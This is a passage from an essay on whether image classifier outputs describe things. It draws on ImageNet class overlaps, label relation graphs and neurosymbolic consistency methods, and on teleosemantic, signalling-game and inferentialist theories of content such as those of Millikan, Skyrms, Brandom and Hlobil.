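Overlapping classes are common. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists pairs of ImageNet classes that are essentially duplicates, including "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and two classes for missiles. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) also identifies classes that contain others. Every Siberian husky (index 250) and every malamute (249) is also an Eskimo dog (248), Indian and African elephants are also tuskers, and a coffee mug is also a cup. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) counts 151 troublesome classes in 48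 groups. Some groups contain different things that tend to appear in the same picture, such as microphones and stages.

Duplicate classes show the problem most clearly. If annotators had divided photographs of the same kind of sunglasses evenly between indices 836 and 837, the loss would be lowest when the network output 0.5 for each. In a perfectly trained network, a photograph of sunglasses would then raise both scores, but any further rise in one would lower the other.

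The people who compiled the list with the huskies dealt with overlaps when they scored the answers. For a picture labeled "Siberian husky", they accepted "Eskimo dog" as correct, but they might not accept "Siberian husky" for a picture labeled "Eskimo dog". They applied this one-way implication after the network had finished.

We also cannot tell from two names whether two indices overlap. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that the class "tiger cat" contains striped tabbies, oncillas (small South American wildcats) and tigers, so we cannot infer that a picture in this class does not show a tiger. An index may respond to less than its class contains. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a classifier whose "sunglass" index had come to detect faces wearing sunglasses, and which failed when no face was visible.

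Engineers can remove the competition by replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each class:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Applying a sigmoid to each of the scores 3, 3 and 0 gives 0.95 for dog, 0.95 for pet and 0.50 for wolf. A collar in the picture raises pet to 0.98 and leaves dog unchanged. But nothing in the output layer prevents the network from giving dog and cat 0.95 each. Training may teach it to avoid giving both high values, since few pictures carry both labels, but this isn't guaranteed.

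An engineer chooses between softmax and sigmoid outputs before training, based on what she knows about the classes. If she chooses softmax and the classes really do exclude one another, the pattern in the outputs matches a real incompatibility. But softmax would impose the same pattern even if the classes could occur together.

### A digit the network had never seen

Similarity is a more promising relation, because the network learns it from pictures. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) point out that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong classes contain information. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot.

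Distillation uses this information to train a second network. Engineers first train a large network, the teacher, in the ordinary way. They then train a smaller one, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities as well as, or instead of, the training labels. Because the probabilities of wrong classes are often too small to affect the loss, they divide all the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

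qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The dog photograph has scores of 3 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat. Using a temperature of 5 changes the probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. This gives the student a target that places the dog closer to the wolves than to the cats, unlike the ordinary target (1, 0, 0).

Hinton's team tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test pictures, and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

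The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test pictures of a 3 correctly, or 87 per cent. Most of its errors on 3s arose because its bias for that class was too low, as expected when 3 was never the right answer in training. When the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the student classified 98.6 per cent of the 3s correctly. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, so the higher figure depends on already knowing which test pictures were 3s. In a more extreme version, the researchers trained the student only on 7s and 8s. It classified 53 per cent of all test digits correctly, and 87 per cent after a similar adjustment of the biases.

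The student was trained without any pictures of 3s, but every picture it received came with a number for index 3. A 2 with a certain curve might get a higher number than one without it. The student apparently learned what a 3 would look like from thousands of such differences. The graded outputs therefore contained information about 3s that the labels of the other digits did not.

Someone could argue that this similarity is a kind of implication because it supports real inferences. If we learn that the animal in the photograph is not a dog, we can use the other two probabilities to decide what to expect instead. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.73 for wolf and 0.27 for cat. "If it isn't a dog, it's probably a wolf" is a useful conclusion, though further information could defeat it. The network supplies the numbers, but with a bare classifier, a person or another program has to draw the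 inference.

There are two reasons to think that similarity and implication are different. First, similarity goes both ways, but implication may not. If huskies look like dogs, then dogs look like huskies, but "husky" implies "dog" and "dog" does not imply "husky". Second, classes can look alike whether one implies the other or rules it out. Dogs look like wolves, and a 2 can look like a 3, although nothing is both a dog and a wolf or both a 2 and a 3.

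Hinton and colleagues group the 15,000 classes of a Google picture collection by which ones a network often predicts together. One group contains "bridge", "suspension bridge", "viaduct" and "chimney". Every suspension bridge is a bridge, but no chimney is. Another group contains "tea party", "Easter" and "bridal shower", and a bridal shower may or may not be a tea party. Grouping classes this way mixes implications, exclusions and mere overlaps, so we would need further information to tell them apart.

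### Label relation graphs

Engineers can specify which classes imply or exclude one another. *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2014) introduced an output layer that uses a graph of the relations between classes. An arrow from "dog" to "husky" means that every husky is a dog. A plain line between "dog" and "cat" means that nothing is both. Two classes with no connection, such as "husky" and "puppy", may or may not apply to the same thing.

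For the four classes animal, dog, husky and cat, the graph needs arrows from animal to dog, from dog to husky and from animal to cat, and a line between dog and cat. Each class either applies or doesn't, which makes 16 combinations, but only five are legal. To find the probability of a legal combination, the computer adds up the scores of the classes that apply, takes the exponential of the sum, and divides it by the total of these exponentials for all legal combinations. Illegal combinations get a probability of zero.

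Suppose the network computes scores of 1 for animal, −1 for dog, 3 for husky and 1 for cat:

| Classes that apply | Sum of scores | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| animal | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| animal, dog | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| animal, dog, husky | 3 | 20.09 | 0.62 |
| animal, cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.23 |
| any of the other 11, such as husky without dog, or dog with cat | – | – | 0 |

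With separate sigmoids, these scores would have given husky 0.95, cat 0.73 and dog only 0.27. Together, those outputs would have indicated a husky that is not a dog, and also a cat, in the same place. With the graph, the probability of dog is the sum of the two rows that include it, or about 0.65. Husky falls to 0.62 and cat to 0.23. Whatever the scores, dog will never be less probable than husky, and the probabilities of dog and cat will never add up to more than 1.

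The graph has no arrow from animal to husky and no line between husky and cat, but both relations follow from the connections that are drawn, and Deng and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such relations. Softmax and separate sigmoids are the two extremes of the method. If every class excludes every other, the result is softmax (with an extra option for "none of these"), and if the graph has no connections, the result is a set of independent sigmoids.

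To test the method, the researchers replaced many of the labels on ImageNet's training pictures with more general ones, so that some pictures of huskies were labelled only "dog". The network still had to choose among the thousand specific classes. With 90 per cent of the labels replaced, accuracy was 55.3 per cent with the graph, 26.2 per cent with a softmax that ignored the pictures with general labels, and 9.3 per cent with separate sigmoids. A network trained on all the specific labels reached 62.6 per cent.

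A softmax over all the labels treats "dog" and "husky" as mutually exclusive. It reached 52.9 per cent accuracy, and it matched the graph when 99 per cent of the labels had been replaced. Deng's team suggest that this false exclusion does little harm because most pictures labelled "dog" show other breeds. So a network can be nearly as accurate with the wrong relations as with the right ones, and accuracy is poor evidence that its outputs imply and exclude one another as the words do.

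Another experiment depended more on the relations. The team trained a network on 40 kinds of animals, then tested whether it could recognise ten others using a table of 85 attributes, which records, for example, that zebras have stripes and do not eat fish. The network had no pictures of these ten animals to learn from, so it had to identify them through their relations to attributes it could detect. It chose the right animal 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 40.5 per cent for an earlier method designed for this task.

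A graph guarantees only that the outputs agree with the graph. For ImageNet, the researchers had a hierarchy but no list of exclusions, so they assumed that two classes exclude each other unless some third class falls under both. This assumption makes "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" incompatible, although every Siberian husky is an Eskimo dog.

### Passing scores up the hierarchy

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, enforce implications more simply. Their network computes a separate sigmoid output for each class, and a final layer replaces each output with the largest among that class and its subclasses. If husky is 0.95 and dog is 0.27, dog becomes 0.95. A class therefore never scores lower than its subclasses, so a "yes" for husky implies a "yes" for dog, whatever threshold the engineer uses for both.

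| Class | Separate sigmoids | Label relation graph | Largest-value layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| dog | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| husky | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| cat | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The layer handles only implications, so it leaves the cat score unchanged. It also always settles a conflict in favour of the specific class. Lowering the husky score to 0.27, because the picture doesn't seem to show a dog, would also satisfy the implication, and some earlier methods did this. The label relation graph does some of both, raising the dog score because the husky score is high and lowering the husky score because the dog score is low.

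Adding the layer creates a problem in training, which the researchers solve by changing the loss. Suppose the picture shows a poodle, and the network outputs 0.3 for husky and 0.1 for dog. The layer raises dog to 0.3. Since a poodle is a dog, training with the ordinary loss would push the dog value higher. But that value now comes from husky, so training would raise husky and leave the network's own output for dog unchanged. The new loss uses the husky value for dog only when the picture shows a husky, so in this case training lowers husky and raises dog.

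The method was tested on 20 datasets, most of them about gene functions, and beat all four rival methods on 17. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extended it to other logical rules.

### How consistent are newer systems?

Without such rules, networks often contradict themselves. In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one output layer for broad categories and another for specific ones. One network classified a photograph as "feather boa" at the specific level and "motor vehicle" at the broad level. The specific answer was based on what a person was wearing, and the broad answer was based on a bicycle.

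"Feather boa" and "motor vehicle" exclude each other only if they are about the same thing, and these two answers arguably weren't. Park's team therefore made the two output layers use related regions of the picture. On one set of benchmarks, this raised the share of pictures with correct answers at every level by 10 percentage points over comparable networks. Their method also uses a loss based on the hierarchy, but much of it is meant to make both answers concern one object.

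Other researchers compare how often different methods obey a set of rules. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond*, generated artificial data from rules about which kinds of things can stand in which relations, much as only artists, and not record labels, can influence an artist. The networks had to classify two things and the relations between them. Across four sets of data, the results were:

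| Method | Answers that obeyed the rules | Answers correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1–31% | 6–31% |
| Penalty for breaking rules in training | 98–100% | 6–31% |
| DeepProbLog, which adds a logic program | about 100% | 2–5% |
| Output layer that allows only legal answers | 100% | 22–50% |

The penalty made the network's answers consistent without making them noticeably more accurate. DeepProbLog's answers almost always followed the rules but were usually wrong. Only the layer that allows only legal answers improved both consistency and accuracy. In two datasets, the ordinary network's share of correct answers is higher than its share of legal ones, which should be impossible if every correct answer is legal, so the two columns may not use quite the same criterion.

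Methods that guarantee legal answers used to be too slow for large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) computes in advance which values of each output are compatible with the earlier ones, then shifts the network's probabilities until a legal value is the most probable. The system found a valid path across a 30 by 30 map every time, while faster approximate methods did so less than 7 per cent of the time. The tests covered pathfinding, sudoku and arithmetic, so they do not show how well the system would handle a hierarchy of classes.

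*A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) uses a softer rule. The system replaces its broad answer with the one that its specific answer implies, but only if it is confident of the specific answer and not of the broad one. If it is confident of both, it keeps both, even when they conflict.

A network can also learn rules from its training data without being given them. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated data that obeyed certain logical rules and trained several networks on it. An ordinary network with independent outputs broke the rules in 4 to 10.5 per cent of cases. A network that computed its outputs one after another, using the earlier ones to compute the later ones, broke them in at most 1.1 per cent of cases, although it was never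 given the rules. It was also more accurate than an ordinary network combined with a separate program that replaced each rule-breaking output with the nearest valid one. On the tightest rules, a built-in layer descended from Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's slightly lowered accuracy.

### Does a rule give "dog" an inferential role?

There is a good case that outputs linked by a label relation graph describe things. Hlobil and Brandom's scheme applies directly to the graph if we count Γ ⊢ Δ as good when no legal combination includes every class in Γ and none in Δ. Then husky ⊢ dog, dog ⊢ animal and "dog, cat ⊢" are all good, while dog ⊢ husky is not. Adding "grivey" to the premises never changed whether an implication was good, but adding "dog" can. The relations also affect what the network computes, since a high husky score makes dog more probable and cat less. Something now follows from a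 classification within the system, so the system is no longer a bare classifier.

The fact that the engineer put the relations there is a weak objection, because children also learn from other people that huskies are dogs. Brandom holds that it does not matter whether a system learned its responses or was born with them, so it would be odd for him to care more about where its inferences came from.

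A better objection is that the role specifies too little to be the role of "dog", because Chalmers's permutation argument also applies to the graph. Replacing animal, dog, husky and cat with tool, hammer, sledgehammer and saw leaves the graph with the same shape and the same five legal combinations, so the relations cannot determine whether the second class is about dogs or hammers.

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic encounter this problem in practice and call it a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its training data show only whether it should have stopped, so it can get every answer right even if its "red light" output also responds to pedestrians. If engineers later add a rule that the car may go in an emergency when there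 are no pedestrians, it may drive at someone it has classified as a red light.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, count the ways to match outputs with digits in a small case. Four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are that the first and last must sum to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight matchings obey both rules, and two remain even if we fix the second output as 1. Index 0 in an ordinary classifier is less ambiguous because training labels tie it directly to pictures of dogs, but that link comes from tracking and training, and the rules add nothing to it.

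The rules also differ from most of the inferences people draw with "dog". In a label relation graph, a valid implication still holds when premises are added. If no legal combination of labels contains a dog that is not an animal, none contains a basenji that is a dog and not an animal. The graph therefore cannot include "it is a dog, so it barks", which fails for basenjis. Deng's team mention a similar limit, that their graph cannot express that taxis are mostly yellow. A penalty in training tolerates exceptions, but it does not distinguish a quiet basenji from a mistake.

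Someone who thinks the rules merely correlate labels can say that the network resembles a parrot that says "That's red" and then "That's coloured". The largest-value layer only copies a number, and if the engineer had mistakenly drawn an arrow from cat to husky, the layer would copy that number just as reliably. A child who has learned that whales are fish will also draw bad conclusions, but she can give up the belief when she finds out that whales breathe air. Training can't remove the mistaken arrow, even when pictures of huskies conflict with it, because training changes only the network's weights.

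The network that learned its rules from data avoids this difficulty, since different data would have taught it different rules. It also computes later outputs from earlier ones, which is closer to using a classification as a premise than anything the largest-value layer does. But if every dog in the training data had stood on grass, the network could have learned to go from "dog" to "grass" in the same way. Sellars would accept that an inference may have to be discovered, but he would ask whether this one holds for dogs that have not been examined, and whether we could say of a dog indoors that it would have been on grass. The network cannot distinguish regularities that support such claims from accidents of the training data.

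If a built-in rule links "husky" to "animal", then something does follow from the classifier's output, which defeats the simplest version of the argument that classifiers only label. But the rule gives the output little of what "dog" means. "Animal" is another index in the same list, and unless something else uses that index, nothing further follows.

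## What happens downstream of the output

The same network can serve quite different purposes. Suppose engineers train a network on street photographs with three classes, pedestrian (index 0), animal (1) and vehicle (2), and find that it works on toys too. They then copy it, with the same weights, into three machines:

- A photo archive writes the class name into each picture's file, where no person or program ever reads it.
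- A robot arm in a toy factory puts toy people into the left bin, toy animals into the middle bin and toy cars into the right bin.
- A car brakes whenever its front camera sends the network a picture that yields index 0.

Given the same picture, all three copies return the same index. If content depends only on training, the output has the same content in all three machines. The information it carries in Dretske's sense can differ, but only because the machines operate in different surroundings. In the factory, for example, index 0 indicates a plastic figure because no real pedestrian ever passes the camera. Any other difference in content must come from what happens after the output.

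### Consumers

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a sign's content depends on its consumer, the part of a system that uses the sign to guide what it does. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive sign has the function of making it match some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its job when that state of affairs holds.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains how this determines what a descriptive sign means. The sign is true if the world is as it must be for the consumer's normal use of the sign to succeed. This is why she takes the frog's state to be about food.

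Applied to the three machines, this gives:

| Machine | What index 0 leads to | What has to be there for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| Photo archive | a word in a file | nothing |
| Sorting arm | the object goes into the left bin | a toy person |
| Car | the car brakes | something ahead that the car should not hit |

On this theory, the archive's output has no content because it has no consumer, but it would have content if a person searched the archive. A plastic figure that yields index 0 is correctly classified in the factory but wrongly classified on the road. In the car, the content is not quite "pedestrian", because braking for a deer also serves the brake's purpose, while braking for a pedestrian who is safely on the pavement does not.

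Someone who grounds content in training could object that the machines use the same content differently, as two people may act differently on the same news. If a shadow yields index 0, it seems natural to say that the network mistook the shadow for a pedestrian, whichever machine it is in. Millikan cannot say this about the archive, but she can explain why the mistake matters in the car, where it causes a needless stop.

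### Signs that report and direct

Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be directive, as a set of instructions for a shopper. If her bag doesn't match the list, she has bought the wrong things. The same list can be descriptive, as a record of what she bought, and then a mismatch means the list is wrong.

Millikan argues that the simplest signs are both descriptive and directive. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks. The call means "come here and eat", because getting the chicks to the food is its function. It also means "there is food here", because coming helps the chicks only if there is food. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to action, without the chicks having to infer what to do from a belief about food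 and a desire to eat.

The outputs in the arm and the car fit this pattern. In the car, index 0 means both "there is something ahead to stop for" and "stop", and no separate state represents either half. Millikan thinks purely descriptive signs are more advanced because they are useless until the system combines them with a goal through practical inference, which is reasoning about what to do. She therefore agrees with Brandom that pure description requires inference, but thinks a sign can be true or false without inference.

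Storing a sign for later does not make it purely descriptive. Bees may mark the location of nectar on an inner map after watching another bee's dance. If a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as both descriptive and directive. Similarly, a car that stored index 0 for half a second before braking would be no closer to describing. A car that could use the same record to brake, plan another route or warn the cars behind it, depending on its goal, would be closer.

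This contrast may be hard to maintain. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are both descriptive and directive, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations are both. If so, Millikan could not use the contrast to distinguish the car's output from a driver's belief that someone is crossing the road.

### A convention from lanterns and urns

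The strongest case for content without inference comes from a simple game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to defend the idea that meaning can rest on convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that he began with cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, one if by land and two if by sea.

Suppose a watcher in a tower can see which way enemy troops are coming, and defenders below can see only the lanterns. The two routes are equally likely. The payoffs, with the watcher's first, are:

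| | Troops come by land | Troops come by sea |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders block the road | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Defenders guard the shore | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The watcher can follow four rules: one lantern for land and two for sea, the reverse, always one, or always two. The defenders also have four, so there are 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the watcher ignores the route or the defenders ignore the lanterns, so they succeed half the time. Two of the other four always fail. The two that always succeed are Revere's code and its mirror image, in which two lanterns mean land.

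Lewis calls these two combinations signalling systems. Each is stable because anyone who departed from it alone would do worse. One lantern is no better a signal for land than two, so which system people use is a matter of convention.

Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, shows that they can reach a convention by trial and error. The watcher has one urn for each route, containing balls marked "one" and "two". The defenders have one urn for each signal, containing balls marked "road" and "shore". They act on the ball they draw and, after each success, add another of the same kind.

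Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The troops come by land, the watcher happens to draw "one", and the defenders happen to draw "road". They succeed, so each side adds another ball of the kind it drew. The watcher will now show one lantern for land with probability 2/3, and the defenders will respond to one lantern by blocking the road with the same probability.

This also affects what happens when the troops come by sea. The watcher is still equally likely to show one lantern or two, but one lantern now gets the defenders to the shore only a third of the time, while two lanterns do so half the time. Successes will therefore tend to add balls for two lanterns, so a lucky success with one signal also starts to establish the use of the other. Skyrms reports a proof that this process ends in a signalling system with probability 1.

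Evolution can produce the same result if successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. In the model Skyrms uses, the share p(A) of a population that follows strategy A changes at the rate

dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U]

Here U(A) is what followers of A earn on average, and U is the average for everyone, whatever strategy they follow. Suppose half the watchers use Revere's code and half use its mirror image, but 60 per cent of the defenders respond according to Revere's. Watchers who use Revere's code get an average payoff of 0.6, and the others get 0.4. Revere's code therefore spreads among watchers at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. As more watchers use it, defenders who follow it also do better, and eventually nearly everyone uses it.

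A convention is less certain if one state is much more common than the other. If the troops nearly always come by land, defenders can do well by blocking the road whatever the lanterns show. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, note that evolving populations often settle into such habits, and that the signals then carry no information. The same could happen with a car that rarely met pedestrians, if hitting one were no worse than stopping needlessly. The signal is worth using because hitting someone is much worse.

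### Information and false signals

Skyrms measures the information a signal carries by how much it changes the probability of each state:

log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

In Revere's code, one lantern doubles the probability of land from 0.5 to 1, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information in favour of land. In the invented test with dogs and wolves, the output "dog" raised the probability of a dog from 0.50 to 0.82, or about 0.71 bits, and lowered the probability of a wolf from 0.50 to 0.18, or about −1.46 bits. The average of these two figures, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for the lantern.

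However, a signal can carry information and still fail to communicate it. Suppose the defenders have the code backwards and always go to the wrong place. One lantern still carries one bit about the route and one bit about what the defenders will do. Skyrms says that information gets across perfectly only if the defenders act as they would have if they had seen the troops themselves.

False signals are a further problem. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's account of content, like other information-based theories, has trouble with misrepresentation. Shea and colleagues respond to such problems by distinguishing informational content, which is the probabilities of the various states given the signal, from functional content. A signal has functional content only if some selection process keeps the signalling system stable and the receiver responds to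 the signal differently than to at least one other signal. Its functional content is then the state or states in which the response leaves both sender and receiver better off than they would be, on average, without signals.

For the car, suppose that in every 100 cases of index 0, a person is in the road in 60, a deer in 10 and only a shadow in 30. Compared with the best average result without signals, braking is worth 10 points more for a person, 3 more for a deer, and 1 less for a shadow. Multiplying the gains by the probabilities gives 6 for a person and 0.3 for a deer. We exclude the shadow because braking for it is a loss. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are about 0.95 and 0.05. The functional content is therefore "person or deer", with nearly all the weight on "person", and the 30 shadow cases are errors.

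The calculation assumes that engineers keep or revise both the network and the brake based on how well the car performs. If they froze both and never checked the results, it would be less clear that selection was keeping the system stable.

Players in the lantern game can act by drawing balls from urns, without inferring anything. Skyrms allows for senders and receivers with rich mental lives, but his framework also covers bacteria. The game therefore gives us good reason to think that a signal can be true or false without inference.

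Such a simple signaling game makes a weaker case that the signal describes anything, because it gives us no reason to translate one lantern as "the troops are coming by land" instead of "block the road". The signal's meaning also does not combine with other meanings, whereas a driver who understands "pedestrian" can use it in new combinations, such as "pedestrian pushing a bicycle". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows that even when messages have parts, standard learners in these games coordinate without retaining the information that each part carries, and it constructs learners that do better. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that adding syntax alone would not solve the problem.

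### Does the sorting arm describe toys?

Brandom accepts that "immediately practical" consequences, such as throwing away the boxes with red stickers, are enough to make a label a description. The classifier's output seems to meet this standard when it controls the sorting arm, since the arm puts an object that yields index 0 into the left bin.

The most permissive view counts any regular effect of a classification as a consequence, so the arm does describe toys. In this view's favor, a helper in the attic who knew only that red stickers mean "throw away" would sort boxes much as the arm sorts toys. But rust also has effects, such as weakening bridges and jamming hinges, and Brandom's argument starts from the assumption that rusting iron describes nothing. Even the archive's unread tag has an effect, since it takes up disk space.

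We could exclude these cases by counting only effects that the classification has the function of producing, since rust does not have the function of jamming hinges. But this brings us back to Millikan's consumers. They help explain how both the arm's output and the hen's call could be true or false, yet Millikan does not regard the hen's call as purely descriptive.

Brandom himself requires more than an effect. He says that classifying a thing can make it *appropriate* to keep, examine or discard it, and he counts this as practical inference. We can tell the helper that she has drawn the wrong conclusion if she puts a box with a red sticker among those to keep, but if the arm drops a toy person into the right-hand bin, we look for a fault such as a loose cable.

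Brandom uses the example of a berry in someone's hand to show how classifications can serve as reasons. Because the berry is both a raspberry and red, it is appropriate to classify it as ripe, and so perhaps to eat it. Neither classification would be enough alone, and the arm has only one to work with.

Engineers could add a scale so that the arm puts underweight toys in a reject bin, whatever index the classifier outputs. Index 0 would still normally send a toy to the left bin, but the toy's weight could override this step, which makes the step look more like an inference. However, the engineers would have to foresee this exception. The arm would still put a toy person with wet paint in the left bin, where it would smudge the others, while a human helper who knew what the bins were for might set it aside without instructions. The difference between the arm and the helper is large, but it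 may be one of degree, since people also overlook exceptions.

### Norms from functions

If inferences must be assessable as good or bad, we need to know where the standard comes from. Brandom says it comes from social practice. Hlobil (2022), in *Teleo-Inferentialism*, agrees that norms of inference determine content, but follows Millikan in grounding these norms in functions.

Hlobil starts from capacities that can work well or badly. An immune system has the capacity to protect the body, and it can do this badly even though nobody intends it to do anything. People also have a capacity to infer, and a bad inference is a poor exercise of it. They have to learn to reason about democracy, and they are born with a capacity to learn new inferences like these. What a word means for someone depends on the inferences she would have learned if this capacity had worked properly on the teaching she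 received.

Hlobil tests this on a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose a child has learned "+" only from sums with numbers below 57. Her lessons fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Hlobil says she means addition, because a human learner whose capacities worked properly would learn addition from such lessons. So she is mistaken if she answers "5" to 60 + 60, but the same answer would be correct from a Martian whose learning capacity, when working properly, leads from those lessons to quaddition.

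Hlobil writes about living things, mainly people, so applying his view to the arm means extending it. The arm has a function that it can perform badly, but so does an immune system, and an immune response is not an inference. On his view, the arm could describe toys only if its function were to make inferences.

Hlobil leaves open what the function of inference is, but he mentions several proposals: to help people argue successfully, to lead from fitting attitudes to other fitting attitudes, or to produce knowledge or true beliefs. The arm does none of these things when it moves a toy. So teleo-inferentialism explains how inferences could be good or bad without a community to judge them, but it does little to show that the arm makes inferences.

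### Correction by the environment alone

Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, set a lower standard that many animals can meet. They agree with Brandom that reliable responses alone do not represent anything, but they hold that an animal's inner states represent its surroundings once those states are connected with one another and with action. For example, a hungry animal that recognises a landmark may head for a certain bush, search it for berries and eat them. These connections make its states represent the bush as a place it can reach from the landmark, and the berries as edible.

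Koons and Sachs call such steps material practical inferences. They use an argument from Lewis Carroll to answer the possible objection that an animal can't infer from a predator's presence that it should flee unless it also has the premise that one should flee predators. If every inference needed an extra premise to link its premises to its conclusion, the enlarged set of premises would need another linking premise, and so on without end. Some inferences must therefore be good without one. So the arm may be inferring even though it has no stated rule that toy people go left.

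The environment corrects an animal's inferences. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, finds that it tastes foul, and avoids monarchs afterwards. Koons and Sachs think it would be wrong to say that the bird *ought* not to eat monarchs, because no other bird would hold it to account. People also correct one another. We can tell someone that a fish is not a mammal before the mistake has any consequences for her.

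The sorting arm gets no correction of either kind. If it puts toys in the wrong bin all day, nothing that happens to the toys changes what it does the next day. The car gets some feedback, because it can measure the remaining distance and brake harder, but this doesn't change its readiness to brake at index 0. After a hundred needless stops for shadows, it will stop for the next one unless engineers retrain it. A car that revised its own rule after needless stops would be more like the bird. Koons and Sachs would not rule it out for being a machine, since they follow Sellars in treating a robot and a guided missile as systems that picture their surroundings for practical purposes.

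### Steps tied to particular contents

Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific transitions from ones that work for any content. The step from "there was lightning" to "there will be thunder" is content-specific. It is reliable because of how lightning and thunder are related, and a system has to acquire it specifically for that pair. The step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q" works whatever p and q are. Millikan makes a similar contrast when she says that the hen's call does not pass through an "all-purpose cognitive mechanism".

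In the archive, the output leads to no further step of either kind. The arm has one content-specific transition for each index. The car's transitions are also content-specific, even if they depend on speed and distance, because someone designed them for things a car should not hit. If index 0 stood for plastic bags, the same transitions would often make the car brake unnecessarily.

A car would be further along the scale if it had a general planner that could take any class, any rule about that class and any goal, and work out what to do. Engineers could then give the planner a rule about scooters, and it could combine that rule with everything else it represented. They wouldn't have to add a new connection from "scooter" to the brake.

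Describing does not obviously require such general-purpose reasoning. The material inferences that matter to Brandom, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", are content-specific, so he could not deny that the arm describes things just because all its transitions are content-specific. But general-purpose reasoning would help explain how the helper in the factory can treat wet paint as a reason to set a toy aside, since she has to combine facts that nobody had paired for her in advance.

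### Alarm calls and infants

A common objection to inferentialism is that its requirements for representation are too strict for animals and infants to meet. If only a creature that can give reasons can represent anything, a monkey's alarm call represents nothing. Koons and Sachs think any adequate theory of the mental must allow animals without language to have representational states.

Vervet monkeys make a particular sound when they see a snake, and others that hear it take cover. Shea and colleagues say that the sound means "Snake!" even if many calls are false alarms, because the response has been useful when there was a snake. Koons and Sachs similarly say that a prairie dog's call represents a predator as a threat because approaching predators cause the call and the call sends other prairie dogs into hiding.

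These examples are strong evidence against the view that all content requires inference in Brandom's sense, but he doesn't have to hold that view. His claim is about description, and he allows that some animals may describe. He treats whether chimpanzees and grey parrots can also use a description in an "if" clause as a question for research.

We could test whether a vervet takes the call as a reason by checking whether other information changes its response. A monkey that stayed put because it could see that the snake was dead would be doing more than the chicks in Millikan's example. Some animals may reason without logical words. Koons and Sachs cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who suggests that before tugging at a stick, a chimpanzee might imagine what would happen if she did.

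Millikan mentions a report of a baby who imitated facial expressions 40 minutes after birth. She speculates that one inner state both pictures what the other person is doing and directs what the baby does. If she is right, infants begin with the same sort of sign as the hen's call and later learn to describe. However, later researchers have disputed whether newborns imitate at all.

On Hlobil's account, a toddler who calls a cat "dog" differs from a parrot because she is exercising a capacity to learn inferences. The standards for "dog" therefore already apply to her, even though she has not mastered them. This lets Hlobil count children as concept users without counting the sorting arm as one. But this explanation relies on what is normal for human learners, and Hlobil does not say how we could tell whether a trained machine had a comparable capacity.

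The alarm call also makes it harder to deny content to the car's output. Both the call and the output have typical causes and lead to a response that is useful when the danger is real, although evolution shaped one and engineers the other. Someone who grants content only to the call could reply that only natural selection gives a sign a function of its own, or that a monkey can disregard the call when it has reason to. The second reply relies on inference to explain what the car lacks.

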